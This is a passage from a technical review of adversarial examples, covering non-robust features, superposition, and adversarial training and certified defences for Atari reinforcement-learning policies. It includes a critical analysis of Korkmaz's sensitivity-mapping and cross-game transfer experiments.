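Here L is the classification loss, f is the attacked network, t is the wrong class, the fᵢ are the ten extra networks and y is the correct class. The perturbation has to fool f while the others keep giving the right answer. Tekgul and Asokan's method for making masks that work on only one policy uses a similar idea. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule:

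| Perturbation | Transfers to a new network | Correct class after relabelling | Shifted class after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, l-infinity | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, l-infinity | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, l2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, l2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The non-transferring perturbations fooled the attacked network more than 98% of the time, but a new network learned nothing useful from them. Even the standard l-infinity perturbations produced more shifted answers than correct ones, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found. How heavily a network weights the fragile patterns therefore depends on the method used to compute the perturbation.

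Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile features in the data. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 for black to +1 for white, and a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed with changes of 0.01 per pixel, but a network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

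His last objection was that every dataset has non-robust features under the formal definition, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that takes the same values on all real images and differs only elsewhere. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, made a related point by mixing a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows such mixtures, but argued that the relabelling experiment rules them out as an explanation, because a perturbation would reverse only the useless part and the new classifier would connect the useful part with the wrong label.

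Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing the bugs in a network would therefore not make it robust. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, since the perturbations that did not transfer were the ones from which a new network learned nothing.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* later estimated how common the two kinds are. Its researchers trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier from different random weights and checked how much each successful perturbation changed the copies' average output. They counted a perturbation as a bug if the change was under a tenth of the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. Bugs made up 39.6% of successful perturbations at an l-infinity bound of 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255, and 0.2% at 8/255. The method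 assumes that perturbations transfer because they change features of the data, so its results cannot support that assumption.

### Are the features useful for anything else?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features help with tasks other than predicting labels. They used the filtering method to make robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, then trained networks on each version in four ways. One was ordinary classification, and the other three used no labels and trained networks to match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with natural images. The lowest ratio across the four tasks was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

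Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. Perturbations also transferred well between networks of three designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained on different learning tasks, even when they had the same design.

Part of the gap may come from the set-up. A non-robust image visibly shows one object but carries the label of another, and a network trained without labels gets no signal to represent the faint perturbation instead of the visible object. The original claim was only that these features help predict labels, and Li and colleagues' own results with labels support this. Their stronger contribution is evidence that transfer depends on a shared training signal as well as shared data.

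### Superposition and the state of the dispute

More recent explanations concern how a network represents features internally. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If features rarely occur together, the network can store 100 of them by letting their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The overlaps usually do little harm, but an attacker can make them add up. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker activates each by 0.1, the target receives a false signal of 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

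Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructs them. Making the features rarer increased both superposition and vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. In a real image classifier, they found indirect signs that adversarial training reduces superposition, but they could not change superposition directly, so they could not measure how much of the vulnerability it causes.

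*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses superposition to explain why attacks transfer between networks. In its toy task, networks trained on uncorrelated inputs each arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Networks trained on strongly correlated inputs arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. When networks had enough units to keep all the features at right angles, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. In image classifiers with ten classes, the overlaps between features predicted attacks' side effects on other classes well when the classes had to pass through two units (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly with ten units (0.16). The paper concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

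Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the data and the permitted perturbations, while Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each stores it. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), Elimadi tried to combine the two accounts. He gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made it drop exactly the weak ones. This result was nearly inevitable, because the attacks had a length of roughly 1 or more and no weak feature could exceed 0.2.

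*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives a geometric explanation instead. The inputs that a standard CIFAR-10 classifier confidently assigns to one class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, so every image lies close to every class. Two other 2026 papers extend the feature account. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* applies it to medical scans, and *Natural Jammers* describes unperturbed photographs on which non-robust features mislead standard classifiers.

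The relabelling result still holds. Image data contains useful non-robust features, but some adversarial examples do not use them. Researchers do not yet know how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from these features and how much has other causes.

### What an equivalent test for a policy would need

A relabelling experiment could show what a fall in score cannot: whether a shared perturbation carries information useful for play. The researcher would record observations from a good policy, perturb each one until the policy switches from its action a₀ to another action b, and store the perturbed observation with b as the action to imitate. A new network, trained from fresh random weights on these pairs, would then play the unperturbed game. Several parts of the image experiment would have to change:

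- **A substitute for correct labels.** The measure would again be reward, in this case the reward that the new network collects.
- **A fixed rule for swapping actions that matter.** The rule should make the visible content point to a harmful action. In Pong, swapping two actions that both move the paddle up would change nothing. The researcher would also have to leave out frames in which the choice of action makes little difference.
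- **Separate tests on recorded and new frames.** An image classifier's mistakes do not affect its next image. A policy's mistakes lead to screens that the recorded games may never have contained, so the new network could score badly even if it had learned useful features. The researcher should therefore also check its actions on clean frames from the good policy's games, and compare its score with that of a network trained on unperturbed frames with the original actions.
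- **Controls for other causes.** Random noise of the same size should teach the new network nothing about good play. Neither should perturbations computed on an untrained network, which Hussenot and colleagues found easy to steer. Perturbations selected not to transfer, as in Nakkiran's experiment, would show whether transfer and usefulness go together in policies too.

The filtering experiment would be harder to adapt. A policy that learns by playing generates new frames throughout training, so the researcher would have to filter each one as it appears, which would be extremely slow at 1,000 optimisation steps per image. The researcher could instead train the policy on a fixed set of filtered recordings, but it would then encounter unfiltered frames for the first time when it plays.

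## 2020 to 2021: adversarial training and the first maps of where sensitivity moves

Researchers can change the training instead of filtering the frames. If a policy relies on non-robust features, penalizing that reliance should push it towards other patterns, and researchers can then map its remaining sensitivities. This requires adversarial training that works for policies. SA-DDQN and RADIAL were the first methods to keep Atari scores nearly unchanged under small worst-case perturbations. In 2021, Korkmaz compared SA-DDQN policies with standard ones to see where adversarial training had moved the sensitivity.

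### Penalising changes of action

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried the obvious approach of training the policy with half of the frames perturbed. In Pong, the score on unperturbed frames fell from 21.0 to 10.1, and the score under perturbation stayed at −21.0. In RoadRunner, a chase game, perturbations still cut the score from 22,944 to 14.

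They proposed penalising the policy directly whenever a small perturbation could change its action. Their justification is a theorem: the most value that an adversary can take from a policy is at most a constant α times the largest change in action probabilities that a permitted perturbation can cause in any state. Here

α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (largest reward)

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, α is about 19,800, although no state can be worth more than 100. A DQN's action either changes or stays the same, so the theorem gives a useful guarantee only if no permitted perturbation changes the action in any state. The theorem supports discouraging changes of action, but it does not show that a few remaining changes are harmless.

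Let a₀ again be the policy's action on the clean observation x, and let x′ be any observation in which every brightness value is within ε of its value in x. The penalty is

max( largest value of [Q(x′, a) − Q(x′, a₀)], −c )

where the search runs over every x′ and every action a other than a₀. This is the Carlini-Wagner objective from the defender's side: training adjusts the weights until a₀ stays ahead by at least c everywhere in the permitted region. Zhang and colleagues added a small multiple of this penalty to the usual Q-learning loss. They trained for 1.5 million steps without it, raised ε gradually to 1/255 over the next 4 million, and finished with half a million steps at the full size. They called the result SA-DQN. Korkmaz calls it SA-DDQN because it builds on double DQN, a variant that uses two networks to estimate future value.

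Finding the worst x′ exactly is too slow. One shortcut is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small fast gradient steps and keeps the total change within ε. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so it can underestimate the possible harm. The other shortcut calculates an upper bound on the harm that any perturbation within ε can cause.

### What interval bounds do

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, described the simplest way to calculate such a limit. Each brightness value starts as an interval, such as 0.500 ± 0.004. The program then passes intervals through the network in place of single numbers. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds b, and the input intervals have centres μ and half-widths r, then

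new centres = Wμ + b, new half-widths = |W| r

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. An activation function that sets negative numbers to zero applies to both ends of each interval. At the last layer, every Q-value has an interval that must contain its true value under every permitted perturbation. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

The intervals are often too wide. For example, let an input lie between 0.4 and 0.6, let two units both copy it, and let a third unit subtract one copy from the other. The third unit's output is always 0, but the calculated interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2 because the method treats the two copies as if they varied independently. Such errors grow from layer to layer. Gowal and colleagues found that networks trained to have narrow intervals adapt until the bounds become fairly accurate.

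They also showed by example that surviving PGD does not prove robustness. A small network kept classifying a handwritten eight correctly after 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starting points. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify the eight as a two.

Zhang and colleagues trained one version of SA-DDQN with PGD and another with a method related to interval bounds that is tighter but slower. Under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255, the PGD version's score fell from 33.9 to 23.7 in Freeway and from 34,032 to 20,402 in RoadRunner. The version trained with bounds lost almost no score in any of the four games, and a 50-step attack didn't lower its scores further. It took about 50 hours to train on one GPU, compared with 15 for a standard policy.

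### RADIAL: penalising overlap

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) objected that SA-DDQN requires a fixed margin, which they give as 1, between the chosen action and the others, even when two actions are almost equally good. The network can produce this margin only by raising the highest Q-value and lowering the others. They found that SA-DDQN consistently overestimated its future reward in an episode of Freeway.

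Their own method, RADIAL, minimises

κ · (standard loss) + (1 − κ) · (overlap loss)

with κ = 0.8 for Q-learning on Atari. For the action a taken in x, the overlap loss adds up the following over all other actions y:

D(y) · max( 0, hi(y) − lo(a) + D(y)/2 ), with D(y) = max( 0, Q(x, a) − Q(x, y) )

Here hi(y) is the top of y's interval and lo(a) is the bottom of a's. The factor D(y) gives an overlap more weight when the two actions differ more in value, and the margin D(y)/2 shrinks as their values get closer.

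In the earlier Pong example, the policy's estimates were 0.82 (up), 0.80 (still) and 0.41 (down). If each interval extends 0.15 either way, staying still contributes 0.02 × (0.95 − 0.67 + 0.01), or 0.006, to RADIAL's adversarial loss. Moving down contributes 0.41 × (0.56 − 0.67 + 0.205), or 0.039, which is almost seven times as much, even though only the interval for staying still overlaps with the interval for moving up. RADIAL gives little weight to preventing a swap between two actions with nearly equal estimates because such a swap does little harm.

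Oikarinen and colleagues also tried a loss that is a strict upper bound on the perturbed training loss, but the overlap version worked better for Q-learning. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) built on the overlap version for the same reason.

### Scores with and without perturbation

Oikarinen and colleagues started RADIAL training from the standard policies that Zhang's group had released. They tested standard, SA-DDQN and RADIAL policies under ten-step PGD, averaging the results over 20 runs. SA-DDQN and RADIAL both used perturbations of up to 1/255 in training.

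| Game | Training | Clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Standard | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.85 |
| | SA-DDQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.75 |
| | RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | Standard | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | SA-DDQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.05 | 27.65 |
| | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.35 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist | Standard | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
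| | SA-DDQN | 1,237.6 | 1,237.0 | 1,213.0 | 1,130.0 |
| | RADIAL | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,348 | 1,182.5 |
| RoadRunner | Standard | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DDQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

These gains are large, with little or no loss in clean score, and RADIAL extends them to perturbations five times the size used in training. RADIAL also took 17 hours in total, compared with 35 for SA-DDQN on the same hardware. SA-DDQN collapses in Pong at 5/255 (about 0.02), as Tekgul and Marchal also found with universal perturbations.

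A stable score can also come from a policy that makes little use of the screen. When Oikarinen and colleagues raised RADIAL's margin from half of D(y) to three quarters, the policies scored 4,870 in RoadRunner and 896 in BankHeist at every perturbation size. With the strict upper-bound loss, the Freeway policy scored 21.75 at every size. A Freeway policy that ignored the screen and always moved up would be just as stable, so a robust score means little unless the clean score is also good.

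PGD can also miss the most harmful attacks, because it searches for any change of action, including changes that help. RADIAL's Freeway score, for example, rose slightly under perturbation. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore added a measure called greedy worst-case reward. At each step, it uses interval bounds to list every action that a perturbation might cause, then takes the one with the lowest Q-value. At 1/255 in RoadRunner, RADIAL scored 45,770 on this measure and SA-DDQN scored 0, although SA-DDQN had scored 44,300 under PGD. The zero may exaggerate SA-DDQN's weakness, since wide intervals can put actions on the list that no perturbation could produce. Its true worst case could lie anywhere between 0 and 44,300.

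In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) criticised both methods for treating each step separately. In their example, two routes home are equally good when the observations are unperturbed, but one passes a bomb. A policy that takes this route can fail after a single small deviation, even if perturbations rarely change its actions. They argued that training should also teach the policy to avoid such places.

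### What a certificate covers

Researchers often call methods like these "certified defences". Each certificate applies to one observation. If the calculated limit shows that no other action can overtake a₀ anywhere within ε, the action is certain to stay the same for every perturbation of that size, including ones nobody has thought of. Over 50 test episodes at ε = 1/255, Zhang and colleagues certified 100% of actions in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner, though Oikarinen and colleagues measured 60.2% for SA-DDQN in RoadRunner. The version trained with PGD had no certified actions in any game, even in Pong, where it kept a perfect score under perturbation. The lack of a certificate therefore does not mean that a harmful perturbation exists.

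If every action in an episode has a certificate, the final score is also certain, given the same starting conditions. But with 20 uncertified frames and two possible actions at each, the game can continue in about a million ways. Since a game can also start in many ways, even a perfect certification rate over 50 episodes does not guarantee that the next one will be fully certified. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defence" because the method provides no certificate for unseen data.

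A certificate also does not show that the action was good, and it does not apply to perturbations larger than ε. A slight rotation of the screen moves edges and can change some pixels by far more than 1/255. Oikarinen and colleagues listed changes in brightness and contrast as future work, and in 2023 Korkmaz tested adversarially trained policies on brightness, rotation and similar changes.

### Which small perturbations still work

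In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) computed Carlini-Wagner perturbations for SA-DDQN and standard policies in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. She kept only those that changed the policy's action and altered no brightness value by 1/255 or more. She found such perturbations for the SA-DDQN policies too, and concluded that the certified defence can be overcome within its own bound.

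In RoadRunner, this does not conflict with the certificates, because about half of the actions had no certificate. Freeway is harder to explain, since Zhang and colleagues had certified every action in their test episodes, and a valid certificate rules out any successful perturbation of the observation it covers. Korkmaz may have perturbed observations that their tests did not cover, or used a policy from a different training run. She does not report certification rates for her own policies, how often the search succeeded, or how far the score fell. Her result shows that SA-DDQN training does not protect every observation, but not that a certificate was wrong or that the remaining perturbations do much damage.

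She then used a Fourier transform to test whether the perturbations for the two kinds of policy look different. The transform splits a picture into wave patterns, each with its own direction, spacing and strength. Low frequencies are broad changes, such as one side of the screen becoming slightly brighter than the other, and high frequencies are fine changes from one pixel to the next. The energy of a wave is its squared strength, and the energies of all the waves add up to the squared l2 norm of the picture, up to a constant factor. For each frequency f, Korkmaz added up the energy of all the waves whose horizontal or vertical frequency, whichever is higher, equals f, and averaged the totals over many perturbations.

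In all three games, the perturbations for SA-DDQN policies had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for standard policies. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) had found the same shift in image classifiers. Perturbations for standard classifiers contain more high frequencies, and adversarial training concentrates the perturbations at low frequencies.

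Korkmaz suggests that adversarially trained policies may be more sensitive to low-frequency perturbations. A perturbation's spectrum alone cannot establish this, because it only measures how the perturbation's energy is divided between frequencies. The smallest perturbation that changes the action at a given observation points roughly along the gradient of the gap between the top two Q-values. Suppose this gradient has a strength of 0.9 at high frequencies and 0.4 at low ones. Low frequencies then hold 0.4² / (0.9² + 0.4²), or 16%, of the perturbation's energy. If adversarial training reduces the 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves the 0.4 unchanged, their share rises to 0.4² / (0.1² + 0.4²), or 94%, although the policy is exactly as sensitive to low frequencies as before.

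To tell the two cases apart, researchers can add waves of a fixed size and measure the damage at each frequency. Yin and colleagues did this for image classifiers and found that adversarial training caused a real loss of robustness at the lowest frequencies. When they added only very low-frequency noise, the standard classifier made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy under the most severe change of contrast from 85.66% to 55.29%. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) cites a second 2019 study, by Tsuzuku and Sato, as finding similar results. It is therefore plausible that policies also lose robustness at low frequencies, but Korkmaz's 2021 experiment does not measure this.

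The limit of 1/255 may also affect her comparison. A standard policy is vulnerable to perturbations of this size on almost every observation, but an SA-DDQN policy is vulnerable only on those where the training failed. Part of the difference between the spectra could therefore come from differences in the frames that supplied the perturbations.

### Mapping sensitivity pixel by pixel

In the same paper, Korkmaz proposed two ways to map where on the screen a policy is sensitive. Both set one pixel to zero (black), record the effect, and restore the pixel before moving to the next. They add up the results over many observations.

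KMAP measures the value lost when the missing pixel changes the action. Write x for the original observation and b for the action that the policy takes without pixel (i, j). Then

K(i, j) = Q(x, a₀) − Q(x, b)

Both values come from the original observation, so K is zero unless the action changes. In the Pong example, a pixel whose removal makes the paddle stay still scores 0.82 − 0.80 = 0.02, and one whose removal makes it move down scores 0.41.

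HMAP compares the action probabilities before and after, whether or not the action changes. With π as the softmax of the Q-values and x′ as the observation without the pixel,

H(i, j) = −Σ π(x, a) · log π(x′, a)

where the sum runs over all actions.

In RoadRunner, the standard policy's KMAP pattern was several rows in a part of the screen that the player cannot reach, while the SA-DDQN policy's pattern was a column elsewhere. In Freeway, the standard policy was sensitive in the area where the player moves, while the SA-DDQN policy showed a regular grid. Korkmaz hypothesises that adversarial training separates a policy's vulnerability from the features that matter for playing well. The hypothesis fits Freeway better than RoadRunner, where the standard policy's sensitivity was already outside the area the player can reach.

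The grid may have a simpler cause in the network design that Zhang and colleagues used. The first layer processes the frame in patches of 8 by 8 pixels, with a new patch starting every four pixels. Some pixels therefore have more influence than their neighbours, in a pattern that repeats across the screen regardless of what the game shows.

In BankHeist, both policies were sensitive to the fuel gauge, which matters because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out. Korkmaz takes this as a vulnerability that survives adversarial training. But the two patches she identifies share no pixels, since one covers columns 23 to 25 and the other covers columns 29 to 31. The policies are therefore sensitive to the same object on the screen but not to the same direction in input space. A good player should also respond to the fuel gauge, so this sensitivity need not involve a non-robust feature.

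### How much the maps can show

Korkmaz summarised each map by its sparsity, which she defined as its l1 norm divided by its l2 norm. The ratio is 1 if all the sensitivity lies in one pixel. If it is spread equally over m pixels, the ratio is √m, so squaring the ratio gives an effective number of pixels. SA-DDQN and RADIAL policies take a single 84 by 84 frame instead of a stack of four, so a map has 7,056 pixels and the ratio cannot exceed 84. The KMAP results were:

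| Game | Ratio, standard | Ratio, SA-DDQN | Effective pixels, standard | Effective pixels, SA-DDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 | 20.5 | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 | 4.9 | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 | 11.3 | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 49.8 | 2.0 | 2,480 | 4 |

Sensitivity is much more concentrated in the SA-DDQN policies in every game. But the ratio stays the same if every entry in the map doubles, so it does not show whether a policy has become more or less sensitive overall. KMAP is also zero wherever the action stays the same, so the map will be sparse if adversarial training works and few pixels change the action. The Pong map, with about four effective pixels, could come from a few changed actions. The figures therefore give stronger support to the claim that adversarial training removes sensitivities than to the claim that it creates new ones.

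For HMAP, every sparsity ratio lies between 83.9 and the maximum of 84, because H is usually above zero even for a pixel whose removal has no effect. For such a pixel, H equals the entropy of the action probabilities, which is zero only if the policy is completely certain. Every pixel receives this same amount, which hides the differences between pixels. Subtracting it would have made the map more informative.

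Korkmaz's other summary measure is the entropy of the map after a softmax, which cannot exceed ln 7,056, or about 8.86. A low value should mean a concentrated pattern, but the result depends on the scale of the Q-values. For example, two maps can have the same pattern, with only one pixel above zero, and very different entropies. If that pixel's value is 0.1, the softmax is almost uniform and the entropy is about 8.86. If its value is 20, the entropy is about 0.0003.

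In the published KMAP figures, entropy conflicts with other measures of concentration. The SA-DDQN policy for Pong has the most concentrated map by sparsity, but its entropy is 8.57, close to the maximum. The standard policy for BankHeist has 1,475 effective pixels, but its entropy is 0.0055, which would imply that only one pixel mattered. SA-DDQN's fixed margin also changes the gaps between Q-values, so a difference in entropy between SA-DDQN and standard policies may reflect only a difference in scale.

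Removing a pixel can also change the input far more than a small perturbation does. Turning a white pixel black changes it by 1, which is 255 times the limit that SA-DDQN trains against. This change has an l2 norm of 1, while changing all 7,056 pixels by 1/255 gives an l2 norm of only 0.33. A pixel that is already black does not change at all, so KMAP cannot detect sensitivity in black areas. The maps can show that a policy depends on particular pixels, but the changes used to make them are too large to test for non-robust features.

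In *Non-Robust Feature Mapping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training removes one set of non-robust features and creates another that is more intrinsic to the training method. The changed patterns in RoadRunner and Freeway are consistent with this, but her tables give only one value for each game and training method. Two standard policies that start from different random weights might also produce different maps. She could attribute the new patterns to adversarial training only if those maps were similar.

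## 2022: testing whether sensitive directions are shared across states, games and algorithms

Korkmaz's 2021 maps suggested that adversarial training replaces a policy's old sensitivities with new ones. In her 2022 paper, she compared policies more directly by computing a harmful direction on one policy and adding it to the observations of another. She did this with policies for different games and with both standard and SA-DDQN policies. Many of the directions also harmed the second policy, and she concluded that different Atari games contain correlated non-robust features. However, directions from one of her two perturbation methods transferred between games much less reliably than directions from the other.

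### From one frame to a fixed step

Korkmaz calls a direction sensitive if a small step along it sharply lowers the expected reward, while a step of the same length in a random direction does not. To test a candidate, she needs a direction and a step length.

The direction comes from a single observation. A Carlini-Wagner or elastic-net search finds a small perturbation δ that changes the policy's action there. She keeps only the direction of δ and gives it a fixed l2 norm κ, so the vector that she adds to other observations is

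κ · δ / ‖δ‖₂

The rescaling matters because minimal perturbations transfer poorly, as Tekgul and Asokan later found with their fingerprints. A longer step in the same direction is more likely to work on other frames and policies.

Korkmaz sets κ at a level where Gaussian noise of the same l2 norm does little harm, so the low impact of noise is a condition of the experiment rather than a finding. She does not give the value of κ or say whether it was the same in every game, which makes it hard to tell how small the steps were. Policies can tolerate a lot of noise. Kos and Song's Pong policy, for example, withstood random noise with about 11 times the l2 norm of the gradient perturbations that were effective against it.

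The choice of κ also determines how much two policies must have in common before a direction counts as shared. Suppose a step of length 1 along a policy's own gradient is enough to change its action, and κ is 10. If another policy's direction has a cosine of 0.2 with this gradient, it has the same effect as a step of length 2 along the gradient, and the action changes. A random direction, with a typical cosine of 0.006, has the effect of a step of 0.06, and the action stays the same. If κ were 3, the other policy's direction would have the effect of a step of only 0.6, which is too small to change the action, so the direction would not count as shared.

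Korkmaz used five settings:

| Setting | Source of the direction | Where she adds it |
|---|---|---|
| Every state | The current observation | That observation only |
| Another episode | One random observation from a different episode of the same game | Every observation in an episode |
| Another game | One random observation from a different game | Every observation in an episode |
| Another algorithm | One random observation, with a standard policy | Every observation of an SA-DDQN policy for the same game |
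| Another algorithm and game | One random observation from a different game, with a standard policy | Every observation of an SA-DDQN policy |

The first setting is the baseline. If a single fixed direction does about as much harm as a new direction in every state, then many states share it. Each game has its own trained network, so a direction that still works in a different game has carried over to a network with different weights, trained on different images. This is stronger evidence of shared directions than the universal perturbations of Tekgul and Marchal, which they computed with a copy of the attacked policy's weights.

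The standard policies used double DQN with prioritised replay, a scheme that trains more often on the experiences that the network predicted worst.

### One test from start to finish

The most general setting changes both the algorithm and the game. In one such test, the direction came from CrazyClimber, a game about climbing a tower, and the attacked policy played RoadRunner:

1. A standard policy plays an episode of CrazyClimber, and the program picks one observation at random.
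2. A search finds a small perturbation that changes the policy's action on that observation.
3. The program scales the perturbation to length κ and stores it.
4. An SA-DDQN policy plays an episode of RoadRunner. At each step, the program adds the stored vector to the observation, and the policy takes the action with the highest Q-value for the perturbed observation. The game responds to this action as usual.
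5. The program records the final score. The average over ten episodes gives the impact.

In this case Korkmaz measured an impact of 0.546. The attack used no RoadRunner frames and no information about the RoadRunner policy's weights, apart from whatever she needed to choose κ.

### Results for six games

The impacts for standard policies were:

| Game | Gaussian noise | Elastic-net, every state | Elastic-net, another episode | Elastic-net, another game | Carlini-Wagner, every state | Carlini-Wagner, another episode | Carlini-Wagner, another game |
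|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.078 | 0.646 | 0.764 | 0.496 | 0.694 | 0.118 | 0.022 |
| RoadRunner | 0.027 | 0.821 | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.876 | 0.649 | 0.919 |
| JamesBond | 0.038 | 0.098 | 0.612 | 0.910 | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.304 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.054 | 0.750 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.646 | 0.956 | 0.036 |
| TimePilot | 0.031 | 0.815 | 0.517 | 0.312 | 0.334 | 0.228 | 0.017 |
| Pong | 0.045 | 0.995 | 1.0 | 0.946 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.966 |

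With the elastic-net method, a single direction from another episode or another game did much more harm than noise in all six games. Impacts for directions from another game ranged from 0.312 in TimePilot to 0.993 in CrazyClimber. In Pong, an impact of 0.946 means a score of about −18.7 if the clean score is 21.

In BankHeist, RoadRunner, JamesBond and CrazyClimber, the fixed elastic-net direction from another episode did more harm than a new direction computed for each state. The difference was largest in JamesBond, where the impact rose from 0.098 to 0.612. A new minimal perturbation tends to switch the policy to its second choice, which may be almost as good as the first. A fixed direction can keep pushing the policy towards the same wrong action, as Korkmaz observed in JamesBond. The "every state" setting is therefore a useful baseline, but not an upper limit on the harm.

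Carlini-Wagner directions from another game had a large impact in RoadRunner (0.919) and Pong (0.966) and a moderate one in JamesBond (0.304). In BankHeist (0.022), CrazyClimber (0.036) and TimePilot (0.017), they did slightly less harm than noise, although the differences are within the margin of error. All six policies were vulnerable to elastic-net directions from another game but only three to Carlini-Wagner directions, so a policy's vulnerability to such directions depends on the method.

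The three failures do not all mean the same thing. In BankHeist, the Carlini-Wagner direction had an impact of only 0.118 on other episodes of the same game, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.078 for noise. Since that direction was barely shared between frames of one game, its low impact between games is unsurprising. CrazyClimber is more informative because a direction from the game itself had an impact of 0.956, while the direction from another game had no effect. The reverse happened in JamesBond, where a Carlini-Wagner direction from the game itself did no more harm than noise, but one from another game did more.

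Korkmaz does not name the game that supplied each direction in this table, or say whether both methods used the same one. Part of the contrast in CrazyClimber (0.993 versus 0.036) could therefore come from a different source game or frame.

She concludes from these results that the elastic-net method identifies sensitive directions more consistently. This is reasonable if the aim is to find at least one shared direction. Her conclusion does not support the general claim that a policy's sensitive directions carry over to other games, because a policy's action also changes easily along the Carlini-Wagner directions, and half of those did not carry over.

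Korkmaz's later summaries leave this qualification out. In 2024, she wrote that the 2022 result showed that policies learn similar adversarial directions across games, "intrinsic to the training environment". Her 2026 slides, *Reinforcement Learning Security and Safety*, add that an attacker does not need to know the target's training algorithm, network or game. The elastic-net results support this for the games she tested, but Carlini-Wagner directions would have failed in half of them.

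### Why elastic-net directions transfer better

Image classifiers show a similar difference between the two methods. Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits and tested them on one protected by defensive distillation, which trains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier one. When the perturbations only just crossed the decision boundary (k = 0), neither method transferred well. With larger margins, the best success rates were nearly 99% for elastic-net perturbations and nearly 88% for Carlini-Wagner perturbations. Rescaling a perturbation to length κ probably helps for the same reason as a larger margin, since both can move the input well past the boundary.

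The l1 perturbations of Huang and colleagues had also transferred unusually well, so perturbations concentrated on a few pixels did better in all three studies.

One reason may be that they change each of those pixels more. The average norms Chen and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 imply that an elastic-net perturbation is spread over the equivalent of about 270 of an image's 3,072 brightness values, and a Carlini-Wagner perturbation over about 1,200. (This is the same measure as the effective number of pixels in Korkmaz's 2021 maps.) If the two perturbations have the same l2 norm, the elastic-net one changes each affected value by about twice as much.

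This creates a problem for the noise control. If κ is 1, Gaussian noise with that l2 norm typically changes each of the 28,224 values in an Atari observation by about 0.006, or one and a half grey levels. A perturbation with the same norm, spread evenly over only 100 values, changes each by 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. Unlike the noise, it could create a mark that acts like the false ball in the l1 attack on Pong, which needs no non-robust feature to work.

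A better control, which Korkmaz did not run, would move the entries of the elastic-net perturbation to random positions. This would keep its l1, l2 and l-infinity norms but destroy the pattern that the search found. If the shuffled version did little harm, the pattern must matter, but if it did as much harm as the original, the transfer between games would show only that Atari policies perform badly when a few pixels are strongly altered. Since Carlini-Wagner perturbations are usually less concentrated, their high impacts in RoadRunner and Pong are probably better evidence of sharing between games than the elastic-net impacts.

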